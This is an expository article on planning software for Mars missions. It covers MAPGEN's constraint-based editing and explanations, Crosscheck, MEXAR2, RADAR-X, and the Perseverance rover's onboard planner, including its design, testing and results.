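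The software can try both orders for one such pair, but 30 pairs have 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, although many of them will be impossible. Dechter and colleagues show that deciding whether any schedule exists is NP-hard once constraints allow such alternatives, so no known method is fast in every case. They suggest choosing one alternative at a time and checking the resulting simple network after each choice. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the program undoes it and tries another, which is called backtracking.

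Suppose MAPGEN puts P first. The same preference for small changes favors this order if P comes before D in the reference schedule. The plan now has H at 25, P at 60, D at 100 and A at 130. P's latest start falls from 100 to 90, because the drive has to follow it and still finish by 180.

If the operator now tries to drag P to 95, it stops at 90. Moving P later also pushes the drive, D, later, and when P starts at 90, D starts at 130 and ends exactly when the window closes. The limit comes from an ordering that the software chose, not from a scientist's request or a flight rule.

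### Changing the order with a super-move

Operators sometimes wanted to reverse such an order, so the developers added the super-move, which suspends expedient constraints until the move is complete. If the operator uses a super-move to drag the panorama, P, from 60 to 95, the software can put the drive, D, first. D then has to start by 45 to finish before P starts. The valid schedule closest to the previous one has D at 45, H at 60, P at 95 and A at 165.

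The super-move removes only the obstacles that came from the software's choices, so the constraints from the model and the scientists still apply. If the operator tried to drag P to 105, the software could place it no later than 100, because the measurement would otherwise run past the end of the window.

A draft by Bresina and colleagues describes the super-move as a small act of replanning, though users thought of it as another way of editing. When the operator picks up an activity, the software removes it from the plan, along with its smaller steps and associated subgoals. When the operator drops it, the software searches for a plan that puts the activity as close as possible to the chosen time. If the search fails, the plan stays as it was, so the operator can try an unlikely rearrangement without risking the plan.

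A constrained move keeps every ordering the software has chosen, so its effects are easy to predict. A super-move can rearrange much more, including activities that the operator was not thinking about. The drawback of having both is that the operator has to choose between them. A super-move will help when the software's ordering has stopped a drag, but not when a scientist's requirement has.

MAPGEN also had to keep the underlying plan free of contradictions at all times, because EUROPA could not calculate ranges for a plan that broke a constraint. People often rearrange a crowded schedule by briefly breaking a rule, such as by putting two meetings in one slot before moving one of them. Bresina and colleagues report that users sometimes wanted to work this way. The developers designed a feature to let users switch constraints off and on again, but never had the chance to build it.

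### Limiting the search

Mixed-initiative planning also makes backtracking harder for the search program. Backtracking is easiest when the program has made every decision itself and can retrace its steps. An operator's edit adds a decision that the program did not make and that may contradict its earlier choices. MAPGEN therefore included a procedure that adjusted the plan after a user's change until it was consistent again.

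The search also had to return control quickly, because an operator on a deadline could not wait for the software to try every possible arrangement. EUROPA saved some time by going straight back to an earlier decision that had caused a conflict, without undoing every decision made since. That was not enough for a rover plan, because scientists had deliberately requested more than would fit, and proving that one more photograph cannot fit may require searching a vast number of arrangements.

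MAPGEN's developers dealt with this by limiting the search effort for each activity according to its priority. If an activity exceeded its limit, the program left it out and continued. For example, the program might stop trying to place a routine picture of the sky after 100 attempts but make up to 1,000 attempts to place a measurement the scientists considered essential.

This method gives up completeness, the guarantee of finding a solution whenever one exists. An observation that MAPGEN left out might still have fitted if the search had run longer or made an earlier choice differently. An operator could make some of those choices by hand and run the search again. The compromise is reasonable for a tool that people use interactively, but it would be riskier if the software's first answer were final.

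### Three levels of help

MAPGEN's users wanted to choose how much of the planning to hand over to the software, and the developers gave them three commands. "Plan all" built a complete plan with as many observations as possible. "Plan selected goals" added a group of requests to the existing plan. "Place selected goals" worked on one activity at a time. The operator took an activity from the hopper and indicated roughly when it should happen, and the software searched for a plan that put it as close as possible to that time.

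Bresina and colleagues report that Plan all produced plans with a near-optimal number of science observations, which was the standard its designers had set for it. Operators still rarely used it.

Plans from "plan all" tended to have no intuitive structure, which made them hard for the Tactical Activity Planner to defend at the approval meeting. In early tests, users had already found that a plan built entirely by software was too difficult to analyse in the time available.

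The other reason was that the number of observations is a crude measure of a plan's value. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, points out that combinations of goals have values of their own. If a scientist wants several measurements of the same rock, a plan with 11 observations that completes the set could be worth more than a plan with 12 unrelated ones. The time of day matters too, because a camera needs good light while an infrared spectrometer has to be cold and dark. MAPGEN could enforce a strict time limit, but it had little ability to represent a preference within that limit.

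Operators often used "plan selected goals" instead, which let them add a few observations, look at the result, adjust it and then add more. They also almost always had a complete plan ready to present if time ran out before the approval meeting.

Bresina and colleagues add that using this command repeatedly led to a result similar to that of plan all. Operators therefore seem to have valued being able to follow and shape the plan as it was built, not just the quality of the final schedule. A better model of scientists' preferences would probably not have been enough to make plan all popular. The evidence is limited because it comes from the system's developers, whose workshop paper does not report how often operators chose each command. They also did not test whether operators would have accepted a complete plan with a good explanation.

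The benefits claimed for the system as a whole call for the same caution. Ai-Chang and colleagues write that MAPGEN let engineers build more complex plans, which achieved more science in less time than would otherwise have been possible, but they do not compare teams that planned with and without the software. Bresina and Morris report that MAPGEN was still in daily use after more than two years. This is better evidence that operators found it useful, but it does not show how much more science they did or how much time they saved.

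Smith, who worked at the same NASA centre as MAPGEN's main developers, thought the approach was quite successful but addressed only a small part of the problem. During the first year of operations, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do next. They had to choose their goals before MAPGEN could show which ones fit together. Smith argued that scientists should be able to use planning software during that discussion, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they would have to give up.

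This would give software a larger role than operators had accepted in MAPGEN, and Smith acknowledged that the technology was not ready for it. Researchers had made progress on planning with too many goals, limited resources, preferences and uncertain outcomes, but had made little attempt to handle all of these in one system. A program for the scientists' meeting would also have to offer several substantially different plans, since the group would not yet have agreed on what made one better than another.

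## How the planner explains refusals and takes in preferences

When MAPGEN blocked a change, operators often could not tell why. Bresina and colleagues say the clearest lesson from their work with the rover teams was that operators needed better explanations, especially when the software could not add an activity or let an operator drag one past a limit. MAPGEN was also limited in how it could represent preferences. Both problems arise when observations conflict, because an operator who knows the reason for the conflict still has to decide which observation should take priority.

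### Why the panorama stops at 90

MAPGEN's form of explanation was the nogood, or set of clashing constraints. The blocked drag in the 180-minute example has a short one. The software had put the panorama, P, before the drive, D, and the operator tried to drag P to 95. Five constraints conflict:

- P starts at 95, as the operator asked.
- The panorama takes 40 minutes.
- D starts after P ends, because the software chose that order.
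- The drive takes 50 minutes.
- The window closes at 180.

Under the first four constraints, the drive ends at 95 + 40 + 50 = 185, five minutes too late. This nogood is minimal, so removing any one of its constraints ends the conflict. The heating and the later measurement are not in it because P would stop at 90 even without them.

An operator who saw this list would know to try a super-move.

### Why real nogoods were so long

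In the mission, a nogood that arose during planning could contain hundreds of constraints. Operators found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, which held only the scientists' constraints on whole activities. Only the developers used them in the planner itself, to debug the software.

Much of a nogood's length came from durations. In the example above, the panorama's 40 minutes is a single constraint, but MAPGEN calculated a large activity's duration from its smaller steps. If that duration contributed to a conflict, the nogood included every step. The software's ordering choices also applied to small steps, and a newly added activity brought constraints that the existing plan had not allowed for. A conflict could therefore span much of the day.

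*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) works through a real case with 49 constraints. An operator wanted to add a long measurement with the rover's X-ray spectrometer, which identifies the chemical elements in a rock. A second X-ray measurement had to follow it, and then a reading with the Mössbauer spectrometer, also on the rover's arm. The planner had already scheduled the Mössbauer to be switched on before a communication session with an orbiter.

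The two X-ray measurements needed about 8 hours 39 minutes and 8 hours 11 minutes, and preparing the Mössbauer took another 11 minutes. The total was about 17 hours, but the communication session began less than 12.5 hours into the plan.

### Shortening the explanation

Bresina and colleagues shortened nogoods in two steps. The first replaces an activity's internal steps with its total duration. In the X-ray case, nine constraints on moving the arm, switching on the instrument, collecting data and switching off again become a single duration of 8 hours 39 minutes. The second step merges runs of durations and scientists' constraints, which the operator should already know. On examples from the rover mission, the two steps together typically cut a nogood to about a tenth of its length.

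Bresina and Morris later labelled each constraint by its source, such as a scientist or the planner, and merged neighbouring constraints from the same source. They also used a simpler model of the rover's activities, which reduced the 49 constraints to 30, and merging then reduced those to nine.

From those nine, the software produced a two-part explanation. First, the second X-ray measurement had to start at least 8 hours 39 minutes into the plan to make room for the first measurement. Second, it could start no later than about 4 hours 7 minutes into the plan, because the planner had put the Mössbauer before the communication session. The software included that ordering decision because MAPGEN's screen did not show it.

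The software also suggested removing the Mössbauer reading from the plan, adding the X-ray measurement, and then putting the Mössbauer reading back. This worked because the Mössbauer reading moved to after the communication session, and the plan lost nothing. But such suggestions can fail, because the software does not test them first and they may cause a new conflict elsewhere in the plan.

Bresina and colleagues warned that part of a summary could itself confuse the operator. For example, "planner orderings keep the drive before noon" might summarize a chain of constraints linking a dozen activities that the operator has never thought of as connected. They proposed letting operators expand any part of the summary to see the constraints behind it. By 2006 nobody had tested the explanations on operators, because the few people who used MAPGEN were busy running rovers. The tenfold reduction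 measures the length of the explanations, not how well operators understood them.

The same risk would arise if a language model wrote the summary. It could turn nine constraints into a fluent sentence that gives the wrong reason. Operators could use the planner to catch some of these errors. For example, if the summary wrongly attributed the panorama (P) stopping at 90 to the later measurement, A, removing A from the plan would show that P still stops at 90. Without that check, an operator might cancel A unnecessarily.

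### Requirements and preferences

A hard constraint sets which times are permitted, and a preference ranks those times. In MAPGEN, a scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not add that it should be as close to 12:00 as possible. Operators could approximate this by repeatedly tightening and relaxing the hard constraints. The developers considered that too slow and crude, so they extended the Constraint Editor to accept preferences about when an activity starts or ends and about the gap between two activities.

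Scientists state such preferences one observation at a time, so the software needs a rule for comparing whole schedules. Bresina and colleagues name four. If each preference gives a schedule a score, the rules work as follows:

- **Weakest link:** choose the schedule whose lowest score is highest.
- **Pareto:** reject a schedule if another does at least as well on every score and better on at least one.
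- **Utilitarian:** choose the schedule with the highest total.
- **Stratified egalitarian:** prefer a new schedule if, for some threshold, it raises at least one score that was below the threshold, lowers no other score that was below it, and keeps all the remaining scores at or above it.

An invented example shows how they differ. Scientists want a photograph, a wind reading and a temperature reading, each ideally at 12:00. Both readings must start at least 60 minutes after the photograph and can run at the same time. Each observation scores 10 at its ideal time and loses a point for every ten minutes it is early or late.

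| Schedule | Photograph | Wind reading | Temperature reading | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early photograph | 11:00, scores 4 | 12:00, scores 10 | 12:00, scores 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Shared delay | 11:30, scores 7 | 12:30, scores 7 | 12:30, scores 7 | 21 | 7 |

The utilitarian rule selects the early photograph, because each reading gains a point for every point the photograph loses. The weakest-link rule selects the shared delay. The stratified egalitarian rule with a threshold of 7 does too, because the delay raises the photograph from 4 to 7 and keeps both readings at 7 or above. The Pareto rule rejects neither schedule, because each is better for at least one observation.

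The plan could also include a picture of the sky that does not interfere with anything else. In the shared delay, the weakest-link rule ranks a sky picture that scores 7 and one that scores 10 equally, because the lowest score is 7 either way. The other three rules rank the 10 higher.

The scores may not capture every fact that determines which schedule is better. If a photograph that scores 4 is too dark to use, taking it early wastes an observation. Adding or comparing scores also assumes that a point means the same to every scientist. Under the utilitarian rule, a team could double its influence by splitting one observation into two. The Pareto rule avoids these problems but can leave people with many schedules to choose from.

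Researchers had found efficient methods for all four rules, provided the preferences met certain conditions. Bresina and colleagues planned to use these methods to choose the best set of times within a flexible plan. They had not yet worked out how preferences should guide the harder choice of which activity goes first.

### Explaining why an activity did not fit

Perseverance's scheduling software is easier to explain than MAPGEN because it never reconsiders a choice during a run. Copilot, the program that builds schedules on the ground, places activities one at a time in order of priority and does not move them afterwards. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes a companion tool, Crosscheck, which shows users why an activity was not scheduled.

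Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the priority order where the activity no longer fits. It reruns the scheduler with the activity moved halfway up the order. If the activity fits there, Crosscheck searches the later half, and otherwise the earlier half. The search takes about six runs for the 64th activity in the order. The user then knows that changing anything placed after that point will not help on its own.

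Next, Crosscheck finds the times that satisfy each type of constraint and checks whether they overlap. Suppose an activity has to start between 10:00 and 11:00 but also has to follow a drive that ends at 11:30. Each constraint allows some times, but no time satisfies both. Crosscheck tests single constraints first, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops when it finds a group with no time in common. The number of groups could in theory be enormous, but in realistic plans the conflicting group never had more than three constraints.

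Three is far fewer than the hundreds in a MAPGEN nogood. Much of the difference is probably because each activity the scheduler has already placed has a fixed time, so the explanation can stop at that placement without tracing the reasons for it.

Running out of energy is harder to explain because many activities drain the battery, so Crosscheck ranks them by how much energy each used. In one example, warming up the rover for a drive used the most, so a user might move the drive to later in the day. But the list could mislead users because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused the shortage.

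The developers held weekly sessions in which the mission's science planners built schedules and used Crosscheck to diagnose failures. Agrawal and colleagues report positive feedback and say that users could usually tell from the tool's short notes what to change. Some users found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar and needed more training. The planners were well placed to judge the tool, but the sessions took place before the rover landed. The developers also did not compare the planners' speed or accuracy with and without Crosscheck.

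### Comparing plans instead of explaining them

Planners for the European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft had accepted an automated tool without explanations of this kind. The spacecraft has orbited Mars since December 2003. It cannot point its instruments at Mars and its antenna at Earth at the same time, so it stores its observations and transmits them later. If part of its memory fills up, new data overwrites old data. In the first six months, staff planned the transmissions mostly by hand and struggled to keep up.

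*MEXAR2* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006) describes the program of the same name that took over most of this work in February 2005. Users enter the dates, set priorities for the different parts of the memory, and choose whether to keep some space free in case an observation produces more data than expected. MEXAR2 then calculates how much data to send from each part of the memory in each communication window. It stores every plan with its settings and quality measures, so users can change a setting and compare the results, but they do not ask it why it did something.

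One setting groups small pieces of data before transmission. For a month of data from early 2005, it cut the longest daily command list from 57 commands to 34, and no data was lost with or without it. If a plan shows a risk of data loss, planners can ask the scientists to move an observation.

The developers first had usability evaluators look for faults in the interface. They then asked the real users to think aloud while working with the tool, and interviewed them afterwards. The users were satisfied, and Cesta and colleagues report an estimate that planning took half as long as before. The estimate covers the whole tool, which replaced a mostly manual process, so it does not isolate the benefit of comparing plans.

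An earlier prototype, MEXAR, had put more effort into winning users' trust. In *User Interaction with an Automated Solver*, Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues (2004) describe its "glass box" design, which showed the software's model on screen. They tested it on four doctoral students and research programmers because no mission planners were available. The testers liked the charts but often chose an algorithm at random because the program barely described the options. The developers suggested adding explanations of overbooked communication windows, but MEXAR2 went into daily use without them.

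Its users could probably do without explanations because a transmission plan is easy to judge by the amount of data lost and the number of commands. A rover's daily plan has no comparable measure, so the people who plan it need explanations more.

### Why this plan and not mine?

An operator who already has a plan in mind may want to know why the software did not choose it. Researchers call an answer to "why this and not that?" a contrastive explanation. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that provides them. The user enters an alternative, which can be just a few actions in order. The system finds the smallest correction to the user's understanding of the problem that shows why the alternative cannot work. This requires a model of what the user believes, which the designers assumed the system would have.

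In their demonstration, a fire chief wants to send both small and large fire engines, and to post on social media as well as address the press. The system's model allows neither combination. Its explanation mentions only that the social media post rules out the press address, because that is enough to refute the chief's alternative. A chief who fixed only that problem would then find that the two kinds of engine can't be sent together either.

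RADAR-X also infers the user's preferences from the alternative, so the user does not have to provide scores. It can suggest the plan that keeps as much of the alternative as possible, ask the user to choose between conflicting actions, or list the largest combinations that work. In the demonstration, the explanation took 51 seconds to compute, and finding all the conflicts or workable combinations took about 30 seconds. These times may be acceptable in a meeting but are too slow for somebody dragging activities around a screen.

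The designers tested the explanations on 35 students, none of them mission operators. Each student chose a plan for a simple logistics problem and then saw the system's different plan, which looked wrong because the researchers had withheld two facts. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the system had chosen its plan over all others, and 12 asked why it had not chosen theirs. Among students who learned the two facts one at a time, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who learned both at once.

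This is weak evidence for shorter explanations, because the groups were small and the students chose which question to ask. The withheld facts also made the system's plan the right one to accept, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people reject a bad plan, which is one purpose of a rover team's approval meeting.

### How operators work out what they want

All these tools depend on users telling the software what they want. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, studied how Mars operators tell each other what they want. They interviewed ten people for about an hour each. Four had worked only on Curiosity, and six on both Curiosity and Perseverance. They coded the transcripts using grounded theory, a method that develops categories from what people say instead of starting with a hypothesis, and kept a category only if it appeared in at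 least three contexts.

About 40% of the coded quotations described people who connected scientists with engineers, for instance by explaining the purpose of an observation or proposing a compromise before an argument began. The rest were about keeping colleagues informed and keeping the team to its deadlines. The percentages measure how often each subject came up, which may differ from how much it mattered to the plan.

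The interviews suggest that scientists start with rough ideas and work out their intent through repeated discussion, as new data arrives and engineers tell them what is possible. Chan and colleagues contrast this with planning research that assumes people can state their intent perfectly at the start. If they are right, the preference scores a scientist gives in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon, so a planning tool should make those scores easy to revise.

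Although the study's title refers to "operational trust", the researchers did not measure trust in software. They infer that operators would trust a system more if it assessed risks accurately and explained them clearly. This is plausible, but their interviews did not test it. They also expect stating intent to become harder as rovers make more decisions themselves, because operators will have to say what they want before they know how much time or energy the rover will have.

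## How the Perseverance rover reschedules its own day

A rover's daily plan uses predictions of how long each activity will take and how much energy it will use. Both depend on conditions that planners on Earth can't know in advance, such as how cold a motor will be in the morning. On earlier Mars rovers, and for Perseverance's first two and a half years, teams handled this uncertainty by fixing every start time and allowing more time than each activity would probably need. Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has used an onboard planner that adjusts the schedule during the Martian day.

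### Why a cautious plan wastes time

An invented example shows how a fixed schedule can waste time. A team gives its rover three activities, the first starting at 10:00, and allows 60 minutes for each. The rover is due to sleep at 13:00. The activities actually take 45, 50 and 40 minutes.

| Activity | Time taken | With fixed starts | With early starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 minutes | 10:00–10:45 | 10:00–10:45 |
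| Second | 50 minutes | 11:00–11:50 | 10:45–11:35 |
| Third | 40 minutes | 12:00–12:40 | 11:35–12:15 |
| Rover goes to sleep | | 13:00 | 12:15 |

With fixed start times, the rover is awake for 180 minutes but works for only 135. If each activity can begin when the previous one ends, the rover goes to sleep 45 minutes sooner.

Early starts also help when an activity runs long, because the activities share one margin instead of each having its own. If the second activity takes 75 minutes, it runs past noon in the fixed schedule, and the rover may have to cancel the third. In the flexible schedule, the second runs from 10:45 to 12:00, and the third still finishes by 12:40.

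*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities finished more than 20% early on average. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, gives a figure of 28% from the same study. Planners allowed extra time because an overrun could make the rover cancel the next activity and everything that depended on it, and the team then had to work out where the plan had stopped. They set durations long enough that this happened in fewer than one plan in 100.

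Waiting uses up energy as well as time. As Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars*, Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so it naps during the sol to recharge its battery. Its nuclear generator also produces less power as it ages, which makes wasted time a bigger problem as the mission goes on.

Cautious predictions can lead planners to cut science from a plan before they send it to the rover. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) quotes a report from Curiosity's 1,170th sol, when the team dropped an operation with the rover's mineral analyser and cut back its weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low.

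### What the team sends to the rover

Under the older method, the team sent a master sequence, a set of commands with fixed times for waking, sleeping, heating and starting each activity. For the onboard planner, the team instead sends a plan file that specifies when each activity may run, its expected duration, its priority and the activities it depends on. The team also sets limits for the whole plan, such as the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan starts.

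People still write the command sequence for each activity. The planner schedules each sequence and may skip it, but cannot rewrite it.

Operators use dependencies to keep a flexible plan close to what they intended. For example, a photograph of the rover's new surroundings has to follow the drive that takes it there. An operator can require that the earlier activity succeeded, or only that it finished, even if it failed. A third option, "finished or not scheduled", also lets the later activity run if the planner left the earlier one out.

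Parjan and Gaines describe a test that shows why the third option matters. Four activities, A to D, had to run in order, and B ran so long that there was no time left for C. When D required C to have finished, the planner dropped both C and D. When D used the third option, the planner dropped only C, and D ran normally.

### Placing activities in order of priority

The planner places activities in order of priority, which may differ from the order in which they run. For each activity, it takes the period in which the team allows that activity and removes any times that would break a dependency, exceed the power limit or drain the battery too far. It also has to fit in the heating that the activity needs and the rover's sleep. If a valid time remains, the planner schedules the activity then and moves on to the next.

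The rover's planner, like the ground scheduler Copilot, does not backtrack to change earlier choices, so it can leave out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose two hour-long activities cannot overlap. The one with higher priority may start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, and the other must start between 10:00 and 10:15. The planner puts the first at 10:00 and then has no room for the second. If it could backtrack, it would move the first to 11:00 and fit both in.

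Operators can get the same result by giving the less flexible activity the higher priority. But Gaines and colleagues acknowledge that setting priorities can be difficult, because the planner runs many times a sol and the team cannot know which activities will remain each time. In 2022 they had only a prototype of a method for choosing priorities by simulating many possible days.

### Heating and sleep

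Heating is by far the most complicated part of the planner, according to Gaines. Motors and instruments have to reach a safe temperature before the rover uses them, and stay warm while they work. An activity's energy use depends on when it happens, because colder mornings require more heating. Two activities that use the same part of the rover can share a warm-up if they are close together in time. To limit the calculation, the planner divides the sol into intervals of 10 or 15 minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each.

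Teams using fixed sequences had to assume cold conditions, so heaters often ran longer than necessary. The onboard planner starts from a more realistic prediction and corrects it with the rover's temperature readings. The planner heats a motor for longer and delays the activity if the motor is colder than expected, but it can start heating later if the motor is warmer.

The planner also predicts how the battery's charge will fall while the rover is awake and rise while it sleeps, and schedules naps to keep the charge within the team's limits. Some heaters can run while the main computer is off, so the rover can prepare for an activity without waking early.

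### Adjusting the schedule during the sol

Building a schedule can take tens of seconds, so the planner does not build a new one for every small change. A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and makes minor adjustments. If the rover is idle, the controller can start a later activity early, provided its permitted period has begun and everything it depends on is complete. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, the controller delays it. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner tries to schedule it for another time.

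The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, after a veto or failure, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers a run about every hour while the rover is awake. The planner runs between 5 and 55 times per sol, with an average of about 16 (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*).

Each run takes time, so the planner cannot place new activities in the near future, a period the developers call the commit window. If a run takes 20 seconds, an activity scheduled to start 10 seconds after the run begins would be late before the schedule was ready. The controller handles any activity already due to start during the commit window.

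### How a slow processor shaped the design

Perseverance's main computer runs at 133 MHz and divides its time among about 90 programs, including those that control driving and communication. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. Spacecraft use such slow processors because these processors can withstand radiation, which can corrupt memory. The rover also carries a faster commercial processor in the base station for its former companion, the Ingenuity helicopter. Verma (2026) explains in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that this processor is not hardened against radiation, so engineers had to protect it with software before using it to help the rover locate itself.

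The developers wanted each run of the planner to take less than an estimated 30 seconds, and they gave up backtracking to achieve this. Even so, their formula for the running time includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities can multiply that part of the work by eight. To limit how many activities it considers, the planner schedules only part of a long plan at once. A plan can contain up to 100 activities, and as the rover completes some, the planner brings in others from a waiting list.

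The developers also had to decide what priority to give the planner relative to the rover's other programs. If the priority was too low, the planner would finish slowly and need a longer commit window, wasting some of the time it was supposed to recover, but too high a priority could delay critical work. They ranked it above the software that finds a path during drives, so that the rover could reschedule while driving, but below more critical programs. They then limited how often it ran and left small changes to the controller. The compromise seems to have worked, since Gaines reports an average of six seconds per run in the first year.

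Some refinements were not worth the extra code and testing. The developers had a model that could shorten the commit window when a run was likely to be quick, but the rover uses a fixed-length window. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, lists other features that the flight software contains but the mission decided not to turn on. One is a preferred time for an activity, which MAPGEN's users also lacked.

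### What people still decide

Before the rollout, the developers assured scientists that they would still control what each activity did and when it was allowed to happen. Copilot uses the same algorithms as the rover's onboard planner, so operators see a likely version of the day before they approve it.

The team then simulates the plan with software that closely imitates the rover's own. No simulation can cover every way the sol might go. If each of ten activities can end early, on time or late, there are already 59,049 combinations. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the original idea was to simulate the whole range of outcomes and prevent the bad ones. In practice, the team simulates the most likely outcome and reacts to problems when they arise.

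They justify this on the grounds that the planner has less freedom to arrange a rover's day than it might seem. Most of the cameras work in daylight, several instruments share one mast or one arm, and scientists restrict many observations to certain hours. The team also does not let the planner move communication sessions or choose between different kinds of sol, such as driving and drilling. If something goes wrong, the rover still has the protections that guard against human command errors, including monitors for temperature, power and battery charge. These limits and protections make serious damage unlikely, but they do less to prevent the loss of an observation.

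People can mark an activity as optional, which means that the rover performs it only if it has time and energy to spare. This helps because the team's battery forecast is still too cautious. The forecast includes a lot of awake time that the rover will probably not use, which Hazelrig and colleagues call idle time margin, so a plan can look full when the rover will have energy left over. The team leaves optional activities out of the forecast and relies on the rover to skip any that do not fit. Hazelrig and colleagues present this under the heading "Lie", since the forecast omits work that the rover will probably do.

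The team can also go back to fixed sequences. It did so from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and disrupted communication. It still needs fixed sequences for software updates and for planning while the rover is in safe mode. At the rollout, the mission set criteria for abandoning the planner, such as several consecutive planning shifts of eight hours or more, or any odd behaviour in the heating. As of September 2025, no problem with the planner had forced the team to return to fixed sequences.

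### Tests, trials and training

Earlier onboard planners had flown on simpler spacecraft, and their developers tested them mainly by simulating expected scenarios and varying the details. Perseverance's developers thought this would not be enough, because each new schedule could change how the rest of the sol unfolded, so they concentrated on testing individual functions, such as whether the planner woke the rover correctly or respected a dependency. Reich and Chien report 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. Several of the most serious problems involved heating.

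The tests began in October 2021, after the rover had landed, so the developers could use real data. They made plan files from plans that Perseverance had already carried out and used its records of durations, temperatures and battery charge to make the simulations realistic. They then dropped a formal set of tests that would have varied conditions at random. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the rover had landed with the planner in use. Old plans are a good guide to ordinary sols but cannot cover conditions the rover has not yet encountered.

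Between May and July 2023, the team gave the planner control of the rover on Mars three times. The first trial lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. It showed that the planner could start activities early or late and stop one that ran too long. The second trial added communication sessions, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering activities for an entire sol.

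More than 150 staff took part in a seven-session course that July, with over ten hours of material. In August, operators rehearsed with a nearly identical rover on Earth. They planned a sol, ran the plan on that rover and used the data it returned to plan the next. Waldram reports that the rehearsal met all its objectives except one, which it met in part. That objective concerned heating that continued from one plan into the next. For about the first six months of operations, the mission also staffed a new role, a specialist in the planner's behaviour who could help colleagues during planning and when data came back.

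At first, the planner could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order, so the main benefit was that the rover could sleep sooner. Waldram writes that operators came to trust the planner once they were used to writing constraints and had seen the savings in time and energy. In the second phase, the mission let the planner change the order of activities and add optional ones. The mission began using the last of the planned features in May 2024.

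### Dropped activities and puzzling choices

Some operators were surprised that the rover did not use energy sensibly. The planner usually starts an activity as early as the team allows. If the team allows a start at 8:00, the rover might spend an hour heating a motor that would need only 20 minutes at 11:00. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the mission trained operators to expect this. It also gave them an automated tool to find a more efficient arrangement within the permitted times before they send the plan.

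Very narrow time limits cause a different problem. If a heated activity must start within a few minutes and the motor is colder than predicted, the warm-up may finish too late, and the planner drops the activity even though nothing is wrong with the rover. The planning interface now checks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of leeway and adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and starts heating sooner. This uses more energy for the computer and the heaters, as Chien points out, and so offsets part of the planner's savings.

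Software faults have had little effect on the mission. Gaines counts five anomaly reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner itself, and the rover lost activities in two of those cases. In one, an activity failed to schedule, and the software was only part of the cause. In the other, the rover rejected a plan file after the team activated it in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter. Waldram, who also counts problems with ground tools and procedures, attributes 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and March 2025 to the new system. Six of the 25 involved failed activities. The team caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover.

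Diagnosing a problem can be harder than fixing it. A simple command error is usually easy to spot, but a dropped activity may result from several earlier onboard decisions. The heating software contains workarounds that operators cannot see, and the mission uses three power models that do not fully agree. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics, and that operators tolerate the resulting sense of helplessness only because the benefits are large. Engineers can rerun the planner's code on Earth from the same starting conditions and trace each step, but only after the rover has dropped the activity.

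### Two years of results

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. Chien counts 10,688 scheduling runs, 11,864 activities that users had requested, 17.4 km of driving and eight rock cores. One core came from Cheyava Falls, a rock with features that ancient microbes may have left behind. These figures show that the mission trusts the planner with its most important work. They are weaker evidence that the planner is beneficial, because Perseverance would also have driven and drilled with fixed sequences.

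The record of optional activities is more informative. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. The planner may not account for all of this gain, since some of the optional activities might have fitted into a fixed sequence if the team's forecasts had been less cautious. The high success rate also suggests that the team could have requested more of them. The count weights all activities equally, although a rock core is worth more to the mission than a short film of the sky.

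The planner also lengthened drives. Gaines credits it with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in the first year, including 75 metres on a single drive. The rover had covered about 13 km under the planner by late January 2025, so the gain was roughly 6 or 7%. One drive in 2023 went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a whole sol for other work.

Some measurements also improved. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range, and cautious heating often left it too warm. With the planner, the rover can begin a measurement when the instrument is ready instead of at a fixed time. The improvement is limited, because SHERLOC tolerates little variation in its heating and the team had to make special arrangements for it.

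Saved energy is useful only if the rover can store or spend it. Suppose the battery would end the day at 70% and gain 25 points overnight, reaching 95%. If the planner saves 10 points during the day, the battery fills up before morning and the rover must discard 5 of them. Parjan and Gaines report that the rover discarded 20% of its savings in the first months. The planner can avoid overcharging by keeping the computer on, but Waldram notes that this drains the battery more than discarding the surplus would. He suggests, among other things, scheduling more optional activities and letting the battery run lower.

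Chien thinks the planner helps most by avoiding sols that the rover would otherwise spend recharging, which lets a series of observations finish sooner. He does not estimate how many sols this has saved.

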